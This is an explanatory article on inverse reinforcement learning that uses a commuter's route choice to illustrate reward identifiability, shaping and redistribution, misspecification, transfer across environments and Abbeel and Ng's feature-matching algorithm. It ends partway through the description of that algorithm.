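# Is approximate reward inference enough for choosing good actions? Standards of adequacy in inverse reinforcement learning

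## What does inverse reinforcement learning recover, and why only approximately?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns each step the agent takes a number for how desirable it is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Rudolf Kálmán posed this problem in 1964 as inverse optimal control, according to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates it to revealed preference, the economists' practice of inferring people's preferences from their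 choices.

Engineers use inverse reinforcement learning mostly because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A designer can easily reward the car for matching the speed of the other vehicles, but must then add terms for the gaps in front and behind, and keep tuning the reward. Recordings of people merging are easier to get. In an early success that drew attention to the field, researchers inferred a reward function from an expert's flights of a remote-controlled helicopter and used it to train the helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

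Inverse reinforcement learning recovers only an approximate reward function, and some of the error would remain even with unlimited recordings of behavior. Explaining why requires a few definitions, which one small example can illustrate.

### A driver with two roads

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states an agent can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities for where each action leads, a starting state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

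A driver is choosing her route to work, and her rewards are roughly the minutes she spends driving, with a minus sign in front. At home she can choose the side streets, which take her all the way to work for a reward of −20, or the motorway, which she reaches for a reward of −5. The motorway turns out to be clear on four days in five and jammed on the fifth. If it is clear, the rest of the drive has a reward of −10. If it is jammed, she can leave at the next exit, for a reward of −20, or sit it out, for a reward of −30. The trip ends at work, and she receives no reward after that.

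A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent with γ = 0 as concerned only with the immediate reward, and one with γ close to 1 as far-sighted. Let the driver's γ be 0.9. If she takes the motorway and leaves it whenever there is a jam, her expected return is

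−5 + 0.9 × (0.8 × −10 + 0.2 × −20) = −15.8.

A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best available policy, which here earns −15.8. A driver who always takes the side streets earns −20 and so has a regret of 4.2. One who takes the motorway but sits out every jam earns −17.6 and has a regret of 1.8.

The figure of −15.8 is not a reward. It is a value: the total future reward, discounted over time, that the driver can expect from home under a given way of acting. A value function lists such totals for every state, or for every action in every state, and in the second case researchers write it as Q. The best achievable action values, Q⋆, satisfy the Bellman equation,

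Q⋆(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max over b of Q⋆(s′, b) ],

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over where the action may lead.

An agent that has Q⋆ only has to take the action with the highest value, but an agent that has only R must also know the transition probabilities and plan. If it chose only by immediate reward, it would always head for the motorway, regardless of what came later, because −5 is higher than −20.

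Planning with a reward takes extra work, but the reward stays useful when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks begin, and the motorway is now jammed on four days in five. The driver's rewards have not changed, and planning with them again gives the motorway a value of −21.2, so she should switch to the side streets. The old value function still gives the motorway −15.8 and would send her into the jam. Arora and Doshi repeat Stuart Russell's point that even slight changes in an environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function carries over. A reward also takes less space to store. A policy or value function for route-finding needs separate entries for each destination, so its table grows S-fold for S road segments, whereas *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a single learned reward that serves every destination on a network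 of 200 million states.

### The inverse problem and its behavioural models

In the inverse problem, the learner knows the MDP except for its reward function. It also has either the observed agent's policy or, more realistically, a finite set of recorded trips. The literature calls this agent the expert, whether or not she acts well. The learner has to find the reward function that best explains her behaviour. The meaning of "explains" depends on an assumption about how rewards give rise to behaviour, called the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate count three such models as standard.

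The oldest is optimality: the expert takes an action only if no other action has a higher value.

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q⋆(s, a) = max over b of Q⋆(s, b)

People make mistakes, so many algorithms use a noisier model. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses actions with a probability that rises exponentially with their value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q⋆(s, b))

The larger β is, the closer the driver comes to always choosing the best action. With β = 0.5 and an advantage of 4.2 for the motorway, she takes the motorway on about 89 per cent of mornings.

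The remaining model, maximum causal entropy, moves the randomness into the goal itself. The expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ],

where H is the entropy of her choice in a state (zero if she always does the same thing, highest if she picks evenly) and α is the weight of the bonus. The policy that results again has an exponential form,

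π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b)/α),

except that a "soft" value takes the place of Q⋆. In the Bellman equation, the maximum over next actions gives way to α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s′, b)/α), which counts all the ways of going on and not only the best one. Skalse and Abate offer a traveller's justification. A direct train may be slightly slower than a route with several changes, and a person of limited foresight may still prefer it because it leaves less to go wrong. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress a practical advantage: no set of demonstrations is impossible under this model, since it treats poor choices as random mistakes.

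The two noisy models are similar but can predict different behaviour even in simple cases. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes between two points. Two of the routes share their first stretch. A Boltzmann-rational driver is equally likely to take either road at the first junction, and equally likely to take either branch where the shared stretch divides, so the separate route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. A maximum entropy driver takes each route a third of the time. An observer who saw the 50–25–25 pattern would conclude that the routes are equally good under the Boltzmann model, but that the separate route is better under the maximum entropy model.

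### The zero reward and the feasible set

A large set of reward functions makes the expert's observed policy optimal. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because it gives every policy the same return. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) treats this degeneracy as central to the subject. It proposes a heuristic that chooses, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but the choice reflects the designer's preference rather than evidence from the expert's behaviour.

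Later work keeps the whole set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define the feasible set for an optimal expert as all the rewards r under which her policy earns the highest possible return:

{ r : J(π_E; r) = max over π of J(π; r) }

Here π_E is the expert's policy and J(π; r) is the expected return of a policy π under r. For the driver one can write the set down. Let m be the reward for reaching the motorway, c for finishing on a clear one, x for leaving a jam at the exit, w for waiting in it and d for the side streets. If she always takes the motorway and always leaves a jam, then all an observer can conclude is that

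x ≥ w and m + 0.72c + 0.18x ≥ d.

Two inequalities constrain five unknowns, and many sets of values satisfy both: all zeros, the true numbers, the true numbers times a thousand, or the rewards of someone who hates side streets and does not care about time.

A noisy model narrows down the reward but does not determine it. Under Boltzmann rationality, the zero reward predicts an even split between the roads, but the driver takes the motorway on 89 per cent of mornings, so we can rule that reward out. The frequency of a choice also carries information about how strongly she prefers it, so the inequalities become equations. With β known to be 0.5, her behaviour at home gives m + 0.72c + 0.18x − d = 4.2, and her behaviour in jams gives x − w = 10. But two equations cannot fix five numbers. More generally, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement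 Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that the feasible set is unbounded under each of the three models, even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that grew out of the same research as the article with Abate, says that the learner typically gets a set of dependencies between the rewards of different steps, with no upper or lower limit on the reward of any one step.

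### Which errors more data can cure

An inferred reward can differ from the true reward because the data are finite, because several rewards fit the same behaviour, or because the behavioural model is wrong. People often group these causes together as "uncertainty about the reward", but more observation affects them differently.

Finite data is the tractable part. Suppose an observer has watched the driver for ten mornings. If she took the motorway on nine of them, the Boltzmann formula puts its advantage at 4.4, close to the true 4.2. Had she taken it on eight, the estimate would be 2.8, and had she taken it on all ten it would be infinite. A thousand mornings would settle the matter fairly well. Metelli and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the price in general, for problems of fixed length in which the learner may sample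 any state and action it likes. To estimate the feasible set to within an error ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, any algorithm needs on the order of

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

samples, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. They also showed that plain uniform sampling achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error thus takes about four times the data. The bill grows with the square of the number of states, however, and Lazzati and colleagues proved that for large or continuous state spaces no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently without further assumptions. So "curable" here means curable in principle.

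These samples help us estimate the set of compatible rewards accurately, but they don't make it smaller. This remaining problem is ambiguity, and Lazzati and colleagues write that infinitely many rewards fit "no matter the number of available demonstrations". For example, a different reward function could explain the driver's behavior equally well.

| | Driver's reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
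| Side streets to work | −20 | −20 |
| Home to motorway | −5 | −5 |
| Clear motorway to work | −10 | −12 |
| Jam, leave at the exit | −20 | −12 |
| Jam, sit it out | −30 | −22 |
| Value of the motorway, jams one day in five | −15.8 | −15.8 |
| Value of the motorway, jams four days in five | −21.2 | −15.8 |

With jams on one day in five, the two columns predict exactly the same behaviour under all three models, at home and in the jam. An observer could watch for a century and not tell them apart. (Changes to a reward that leave choices untouched form well-understood families, of which this is a simple case.)

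A new kind of data can resolve ambiguity that more of the same data would leave. If the observer also watches the driver during the roadworks, her choices at home supply a new equation, m + 0.18c + 0.72x − d = −1.2. Subtracting it from the old one gives c − x = 10, which rules out the rival, for which c and x are equal. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for experts whose goal includes an entropy bonus, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, supply the missing information. More recently, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) showed that the feasible set shrinks steadily as demonstrations from further suboptimal experts are added, with tests on a grid world and on the fine-tuning of language models. The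 learner can also ask people to compare outcomes, which Gleave and Toyer recommend for states that the expert never visits, though it demands more of the person. All of these methods need extra environments, experts or answers, which are often unavailable to the learner.

Misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and the expert's actual behaviour, is the source of error that more of the same data can make worse. If the driver takes the side streets every morning because nobody has told her that the motorway has opened, a learner that assumes optimality will infer that she dislikes motorways, and each further morning will add to its confidence. Skalse and Abate regard some misspecification as unavoidable, and note that a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Most algorithms assume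 that the expert discounts the future exponentially and treats risk neutrally, but there is a good deal of evidence that people do neither. A better model can reduce the error, but it has to come from somewhere other than the trips. The damage done by a slightly wrong model varies a great deal with the kind of mistake.

### Copying behaviour and learning what someone wants

Whether this matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, acquiring an expert's skill and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred reward must match the expert's real intentions if the aim is to understand what she wants, but for imitation it only has to help reproduce her behaviour.

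The large route-choice studies belong mostly to the first kind. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to the trips of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and tested it on 7,403 held-out trips. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that minimised travel time. The Google researchers' worldwide model matched drivers' routes exactly in 49.6 per cent of cases, compared with 42.8 per cent for their best hand-designed alternative. Both models were better than the alternatives at matching what drivers did, but on such a test, in an unchanged road network, the driver's true reward and its rival in the table would get identical scores.

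Imitation in a changed environment is more demanding. Lazzati and Metelli mention robots that learn from demonstrations in a simulator and then have to work in the physical world, under constraints the simulator lacked. Rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can then lead to different actions. During the roadworks, a navigation system that planned with the rival reward would keep sending the driver to the motorway, at a regret of 1.2, which may be tolerable. But the rival reward badly misrepresents what she cares about, because it makes getting stuck in a jam and leaving at the exit no worse than having a clear road. In some other town, the same mistake could lead to much greater regret.

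So some errors in a reward function don't affect how well an agent performs, some make it perform slightly worse, and some go unnoticed until circumstances change. Since the expert's reward can't be recovered exactly, the question is how close an inferred reward must be for an agent acting on it to perform acceptably, and how to define "close" and "acceptable".

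## Which different rewards lead to the same choices?

When jams occur on one day in five, the driver's true reward and its rival predict the same behaviour everywhere on the trip, but during the roadworks they lead the driver to choose different roads. This is because two kinds of change turn the true reward into the rival, and one of them leaves the driver's choices unchanged only at a particular frequency of jams. These two kinds of change and rescaling are the only ways to alter a reward without altering how it ranks policies.

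### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If all the driver's rewards double, the return of every policy also doubles, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, is less obvious. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the state's potential. Each step then gains the discounted potential of the state it leads to and loses the potential of the state it leaves:

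R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Whatever a step gains for reaching a state, the next step gives back. Writing out the new return G′ shows this:

G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, as do all later potentials except the last, leaving −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T) after T steps. The second term goes to zero as T grows because γ is below 1, so G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves both the differences between policies and their order.

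Adding a constant to the reward at every step is the special case in which all states have the same potential. The constant has to be added to the steps after the driver reaches work too, because a bonus only for stretches of driving would favour the motorway, which takes two stretches, over the side streets, which take one.

Next-state redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their probability-weighted average. The driver gets −5 for heading to the motorway, whether she finds it clear or jammed. Her choices would be the same if she got −3.2 when it is clear and −12.2 when it is jammed, since 0.8 × −3.2 + 0.2 × −12.2 = −5.

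Those two figures come from the rival reward, which is built by giving the clear motorway a potential of 2, the jammed motorway −8, and home and work 0. Shaping then changes the reward for finishing on a clear motorway from −10 to −12. In a jam, −20 becomes −12 and −30 becomes −22. The −5 for reaching the motorway becomes −3.2 if it is clear and −12.2 if it is jammed. Redistribution sets both back to −5, which gives the rival column of the table.

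Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the list is complete. In a given environment with a given discount factor, two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. (Their proof assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable.)

The arithmetic above covers one direction of the theorem. A sketch of the other starts with a policy's expected return, which is a weighted sum of rewards where each weight is the discounted frequency of a transition under that policy. If two reward functions rank all achievable sets of weights in the same order, their sums can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The factor rescales the reward. The constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, and any change to the reward that does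 this is a combination of shaping and redistribution. Several ways of measuring the distance between rewards build on this theorem.

### A shared best policy is not a shared ranking

Two rewards can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between actions A, B and C, which are worth 10, 9 and 0 under one reward and 10, 0 and 9 under another. A is best under both. If A becomes unavailable and the first reward is the true one, an agent that plans with the second takes C and gets 0 when it could have had 9. The same loss can happen even when A is available, if the agent settles for a policy that scores nearly as well as the best one under the second reward.

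Skalse and Abate also describe every change to the reward that preserves the set of optimal policies. The new reward can be built from any value function, even one unrelated to the original, as long as the optimal actions attain that value exactly and all other actions fall short of it. Those other actions can fall short by any amount, which is why B and C can swap payoffs.

The reward changes that preserve the optimal policies form a much larger family than those that preserve the ranking of policies. Except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, there are always two rewards with the same optimal policies but different rankings.

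### What each behavioural model can identify

If an optimal expert always chooses A from A, B and C, her choices don't show whether she prefers B or C. Optimal behaviour can therefore identify the best policies in the observed environment but not, in general, how the other policies rank.

Even when we observe an optimal policy, we must assume that the expert shows every action she considers optimal. If A and B both had a reward of 10 and she chose A out of habit, her behaviour would also fit a reward that makes B worse. Without that assumption, we also can't rule out the zero reward, because an expert who cares about nothing may act exactly like one with definite aims, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

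A noisy expert reveals more about the reward than an optimal one. With β = 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational expert whose payoffs are 10, 9 and 0 takes A 62 per cent of the time, B about 38 per cent and C 0.4 per cent. With payoffs of 10, 0 and 9, the percentages for B and C swap, so an observer can tell the two rewards apart. Skalse and Abate proved that Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy behaviour both determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution, so an observer with unlimited data learns the full policy ordering in that environment. If she also knows β, or the weight of the entropy bonus, she learns the reward's scale.

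Cao and colleagues counted what is missing. Suppose there are n states with k actions each, and that the reward depends only on the state and the action. The reward then consists of n × k numbers. The expert's policy supplies n × (k − 1) independent ones, since the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n unknowns, one potential per state. For the driver, five unknown rewards and two equations left three free numbers, and these are the potentials of home, the clear motorway and the jammed motorway. (The potential of work is not free, because the observer knows that the rewards there are zero.)

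The noisy models achieve this because they give every action some probability. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) showed that this fails under some alternatives to the entropy bonus, which let the probability of a bad action fall to exactly zero. When two actions both have zero probability, the observer cannot tell which is worse.

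A rule that the expert obeys has a similar effect. In one of their examples, she chooses between actions with rewards of 0 and 2. With the entropy bonus alone, she would take the better action 88 per cent of the time, but a safety constraint caps that share at 75 per cent. An observer who overlooks the constraint infers that the rewards differ by 1.1, while one who knows about it can conclude only that they differ by at least 1.1. People act under many kinds of rules and limits, so this exception probably matters more in practice than its place in the theory suggests.

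### Correct value differences from a reward that looks nothing like the truth

The missing potentials do no harm so long as the agent stays in the environment where the observer watched the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) takes this to its limit. A maximum-entropy learner normally looks for the reward that makes the observed choices most likely, subject to the soft Bellman equation and to a normalisation, an extra condition that selects one reward from the many equivalent ones. Without the normalisation, the problem is a relaxed one with infinitely many solutions. One of them takes no search at all:

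r(s, a) = log π(a | s),

the logarithm of the probability with which the expert takes the action. The paper proves that any bounded solution of the relaxed problem, including this one, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The reason is the telescoping sum. The solutions differ only by shaping, which shifts the value of a state equally for all policies and so drops out of every difference.

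The driver shows how strange such a reward can look. Suppose she maximises her reward plus an entropy bonus with weight α = 2. She then takes the motorway on 89 per cent of mornings and leaves 99.3 per cent of jams. The logarithms, multiplied by 2 to restore the scale, give these rewards:

| | True reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| Side streets to work | −20 | −4.43 |
| Home to motorway | −5 | −0.23 |
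| Clear motorway to work | −10 | 0 |
| Jam, leave at the exit | −20 | −0.01 |
| Jam, sit it out | −30 | −10.01 |
| *Return:* motorway, leaving jams | −15.8 | −0.23 |
| *Return:* motorway, sitting out jams | −17.6 | −2.03 |
| *Return:* side streets | −20 | −4.43 |

You can't work out driving times from the right-hand column. For instance, the clear motorway gets 0 because the driver has no choice to make there. But in both columns, the best return in the last three rows exceeds the other two by 1.8 and 4.2, so the right-hand column gives exactly the correct regrets.

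Anyone who only wants to compare policies in the observed environment can therefore skip reward inference and estimate the expert's choice probabilities, which is called behavioural cloning. During the roadworks, however, the log-probability reward still puts the motorway about 4.2 ahead of the side streets, although the motorway is actually 1.2 behind. The log-probabilities reflect what the driver did when jams were rare and don't separately show how much she dislikes jams.

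### Why shaping survives new dynamics and redistribution does not

The telescoping sum works along every path, regardless of its probability. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) summarises the finding by Ng and his co-authors that two rewards differing by potential shaping have the same optimal policies in all environments. Redistribution preserves only an average that depends on the transition probabilities.

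During the roadworks, the −3.2 for finding the motorway clear and the −12.2 for finding it jammed average −10.4 instead of −5. A reward that keeps the two figures separate still gives the motorway its correct value of −21.2. The rival reward uses −5 in both cases, which is now 5.4 too high on average, so it gives the motorway a value of −15.8.

This also resolves an apparent contradiction in the literature. If shaping is harmless in every environment, knowing a reward up to shaping should be enough. Yet Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, for experts with an entropy bonus, transfer to all nearby dynamics and to new safety constraints requires knowing the reward up to a constant. The results seem to conflict because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, like Cao and colleagues, write the reward as a function of the state and action only, not the outcome. Shaping such a reward means adding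 the *expected* potential of the next state, calculated with the old transition probabilities, so shaping in this notation already includes a redistribution. The rival differs from the true reward by shaping in this sense, and it fails as soon as the roadworks begin.

A shaped reward can lead to different choices when the discount factor changes, even along a single path. Suppose both motorway states have a potential of −30. The driver then receives −32 for reaching the motorway, and later 20 for finishing on a clear road or 10 for leaving a jam. At γ = 0.9 the motorway is worth −15.8, as before. At γ = 0.5 the later rewards are discounted too heavily to offset the penalty that shaping added at the start. The motorway appears to be worth −23, so an agent planning with this reward takes the side streets at −20. With the true reward, the motorway would be worth −11.

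Skalse and Abate proved a general theorem for each failure. If redistribution leaves a model's predicted behaviour unchanged, a reward inferred with that model is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under any other dynamics. The same holds for any other discount factor if shaping leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, except where actions have no influence on what happens next. Both theorems apply to all three standard models. In the worst case, the inferred reward is as far from the true one as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows, even when the new environment is almost identical to the old.

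That result sounds too pessimistic, but the driver example shows where it comes from. If we add 1,000 to the reward for finding the motorway clear and subtract 4,000 from the reward for finding it jammed, the two changes cancel on average when jams occur on 20 per cent of days. When jams occur on 21 per cent of days, the changes lower the motorway's expected reward by 50, so an agent planning with this reward avoids the motorway, at a regret of 4.1. Such a reward is implausible for a commuter, but the behavioural model cannot exclude it because the feasible set is unbounded. A learner that limits the size of rewards should have lower regret, as long as the limit is right.

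### What a second environment adds

Each environment has its own set of undetectable changes, and an observer who has seen the expert in two of them is left only with the changes that both sets contain. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition of Cao and colleagues in these terms. Let the environments have transition probabilities p and q and discount factors γ and γ̃. Identification fails if there are potentials Φ and Ψ, other than constant ones, for which

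γ E_p[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = γ̃ E_q[Ψ(s′)] − Ψ(s)

in every state and for every action. If there are none, the two sets of demonstrations fix the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this setting of two experts with the same reward, and its test for a shared discount factor is a matter of linear algebra. Each environment contributes a matrix with one column per state, and the two matrices side by side must have rank 2n − 1. The missing 1 is the constant, which no environment reveals.

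The task may not require full identification. The roadworks supplied a third equation about the driver, c − x = 10, but left two of her five rewards free, so they fail the test for full identification. Together, the three equations still give the motorway an advantage of 6 − 9p over the side streets when jams occur with probability p. Neither free reward appears in that formula, so the observer can now predict the right road for any frequency of jams. The observer still could not predict it if the driver's discount factor changed.

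One environment is sometimes enough to recover the reward. Cao and colleagues give conditions for doing so when the reward stays the same over a fixed number of steps, and when it does not depend on the action. Their conditions generalise results from Kim and colleagues (2021) and Fu and colleagues (2018). A fixed number of steps helps because the expert faces a different problem at each one. On the last step, the expert's choices reflect only immediate rewards, and each earlier step adds one more step of future rewards.

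Demonstrations don't determine a unique reward, so economists often fix one reference reward in each state by assumption. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) build on this practice by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy. They estimate the rest from demonstrations and prove bounds on the regret in a target environment with different dynamics or a different discount factor. They also show that solving for the source and target environments jointly, rather than one after the other, makes the result less sensitive to errors in the source estimate.

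These guarantees depend on accurate reference values. An observer who assumes −20 for the side streets, −10 for a clear motorway and −20 for leaving a jam recovers the driver's true reward. If she assumes −12 for both motorway figures, she recovers the rival reward, and better statistics will not prevent the wrong choice when there are roadworks.

### How well an approximate reward transfers

So far the observer has known the expert's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, she can find only a reward under which the expert is nearly optimal. In that case, two environments that pass the rank test may not be enough.

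*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. In the first environment, the next state does not depend on the action. In the second, one action in the bad state makes a tiny difference to the next state, and the rank test is satisfied however tiny that difference is. The experts choose almost at random in both environments because their actions have little or no effect on the reward they receive. The *reversed* reward, which treats the good state as the bad one, therefore explains their behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can decide whether to stay in the good state, the reversed reward leads it to keep leaving.

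The example calls for a measure of degree, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour supply one. The undetectable changes in an environment form a flat surface in the space of all rewards, like a line or a plane. If the surfaces of two environments cross at a narrow angle, a reward can lie close to both and far from the truth. The relevant quantities are principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to surfaces of higher dimension. The smallest is always zero, because the constants lie in both surfaces, so what counts is the second, θ₂. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then an agent that plans with this reward in *any* new environment has a regret, counting the entropy bonus, of at most

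ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ depend on the regularisation and on the set of rewards under consideration. Wider angles give better transfer. The authors observed this in a small grid world with wind, where they learned a reward from one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind and tested it in a south wind. The stronger the wind, and so the larger the angle, the better the reward transferred.

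The formula gives only weak assurance in practice. For the usual entropy bonus with weight α, the bound contains the factor exp(2R / (α(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. With R and α equal to 1 and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 485 million, so the demonstrations would have to determine the experts' behaviour with unrealistic precision. The paper acknowledges that the constants tend to be large and points out that they describe the worst case. It is an open question whether better constants exist.

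For a single expert, they prove a local guarantee. The regret in a new environment is at most

(2/η) × max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) },

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. Similar dynamics mean a small angle and a small loss. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems of Skalse and Abate, who allow rewards of any size and so have no finite D. The reward with +1,000 and −4,000 is the kind of candidate that a bound on D removes. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but leave the term with D untouched.

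These results bear on the claim, which has motivated the field since Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, that the reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) compared inferred rewards with imitation. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 expert trajectories from a training set of 10 environments, and measured its largest regret over 1,000 unseen environments. The environments differed from each other about equally in one kind of training set and unevenly in another.

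| Method | Evenly different training set | Unevenly different training set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Imitation designed to withstand changes in dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward learned from all environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned from the most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |

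*Worst-case regret × 100, including the entropy bonus; lower is better.*

A reward learned in a single environment did worse than copying the expert's behaviour (cloning). The expert's actual reward transfers to new environments because, by definition, it does not depend on the dynamics. A reward inferred from one environment may not transfer, because part of it is arbitrary and a planner in a new environment will act on that part too. Rewards learned across several environments did better than cloning, though with the uneven training set the margin was negligible unless the learner chose which environments to observe the expert in. The conditions were also favourable, since the simulated experts behaved exactly as the learner assumed.

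Villin and colleagues also proved a bound that explains the pattern. The regret in an unseen environment has one part that shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and another that comes from aspects of the reward that matter there but that no training environment reveals. More demonstrations from the same environments cannot reduce the second part.

Their method therefore looks for the environment that would add the most information. From a set of 100 random mazes, it often picked ones that the expert could not solve. When every goal was walled off in an otherwise open maze, the expert wandered at random, so the learner inferred that she valued all the reachable squares equally. Without a warm-up phase, the method did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100.

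## Can an agent match the expert without recovering the reward?

An agent that stays in the environment where it watched the expert avoids most of these problems. It can aim to earn as much reward as she does without learning what that reward is. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this is possible if the reward depends only on features that a designer can list and measure.

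### Matching feature totals

Suppose k features describe each state, and each feature is a number between 0 and 1, such as whether a car is in the right lane or touching another car. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w lists their weights. The learner knows φ but not w. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

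A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of the features that it accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum, and the policy's expected return is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same return under every w. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, then

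| w·μ(π) − w·μ_E | ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the length of w is never more than the sum of its absolute values.

For example, suppose a motorist uses only the right and middle lanes, and there is one feature for each. With γ = 0.9, the discounted steps of a long drive add up to 10. The expert's feature expectations are (6, 4) and the learner's are (5.9, 4.1), so the learner's loss is 0.1w₁ − 0.1w₂. This is never more than 0.1 under the allowed weights. It reaches 0.1 if only the right lane matters. If only the middle lane matters, the learner earns 0.1 more than the expert, and if both matter equally there is no difference. (The general inequality gives 0.14, the Euclidean distance between the two points, so it is slightly loose here.)

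### The max-margin algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a matching policy by trying out one reward after another:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t. In symbols, t is the maximum over w of the minimum over j of w·(μ_E − μ_j).
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
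4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for the reward w·φ.
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

When the search stops, for every allowed w, at least one policy on the list does nearly as well as the expert. That policy depends on w, so either a person inspects the list and picks one, or the learner mixes them. To mix them, the learner finds the weighted average of their feature expectations that is closest to μ_E. At the start of each run, it draws one policy at random, using the weights as probabilities, and follows it for the whole run. The mixture needs at most k + 1 policies.

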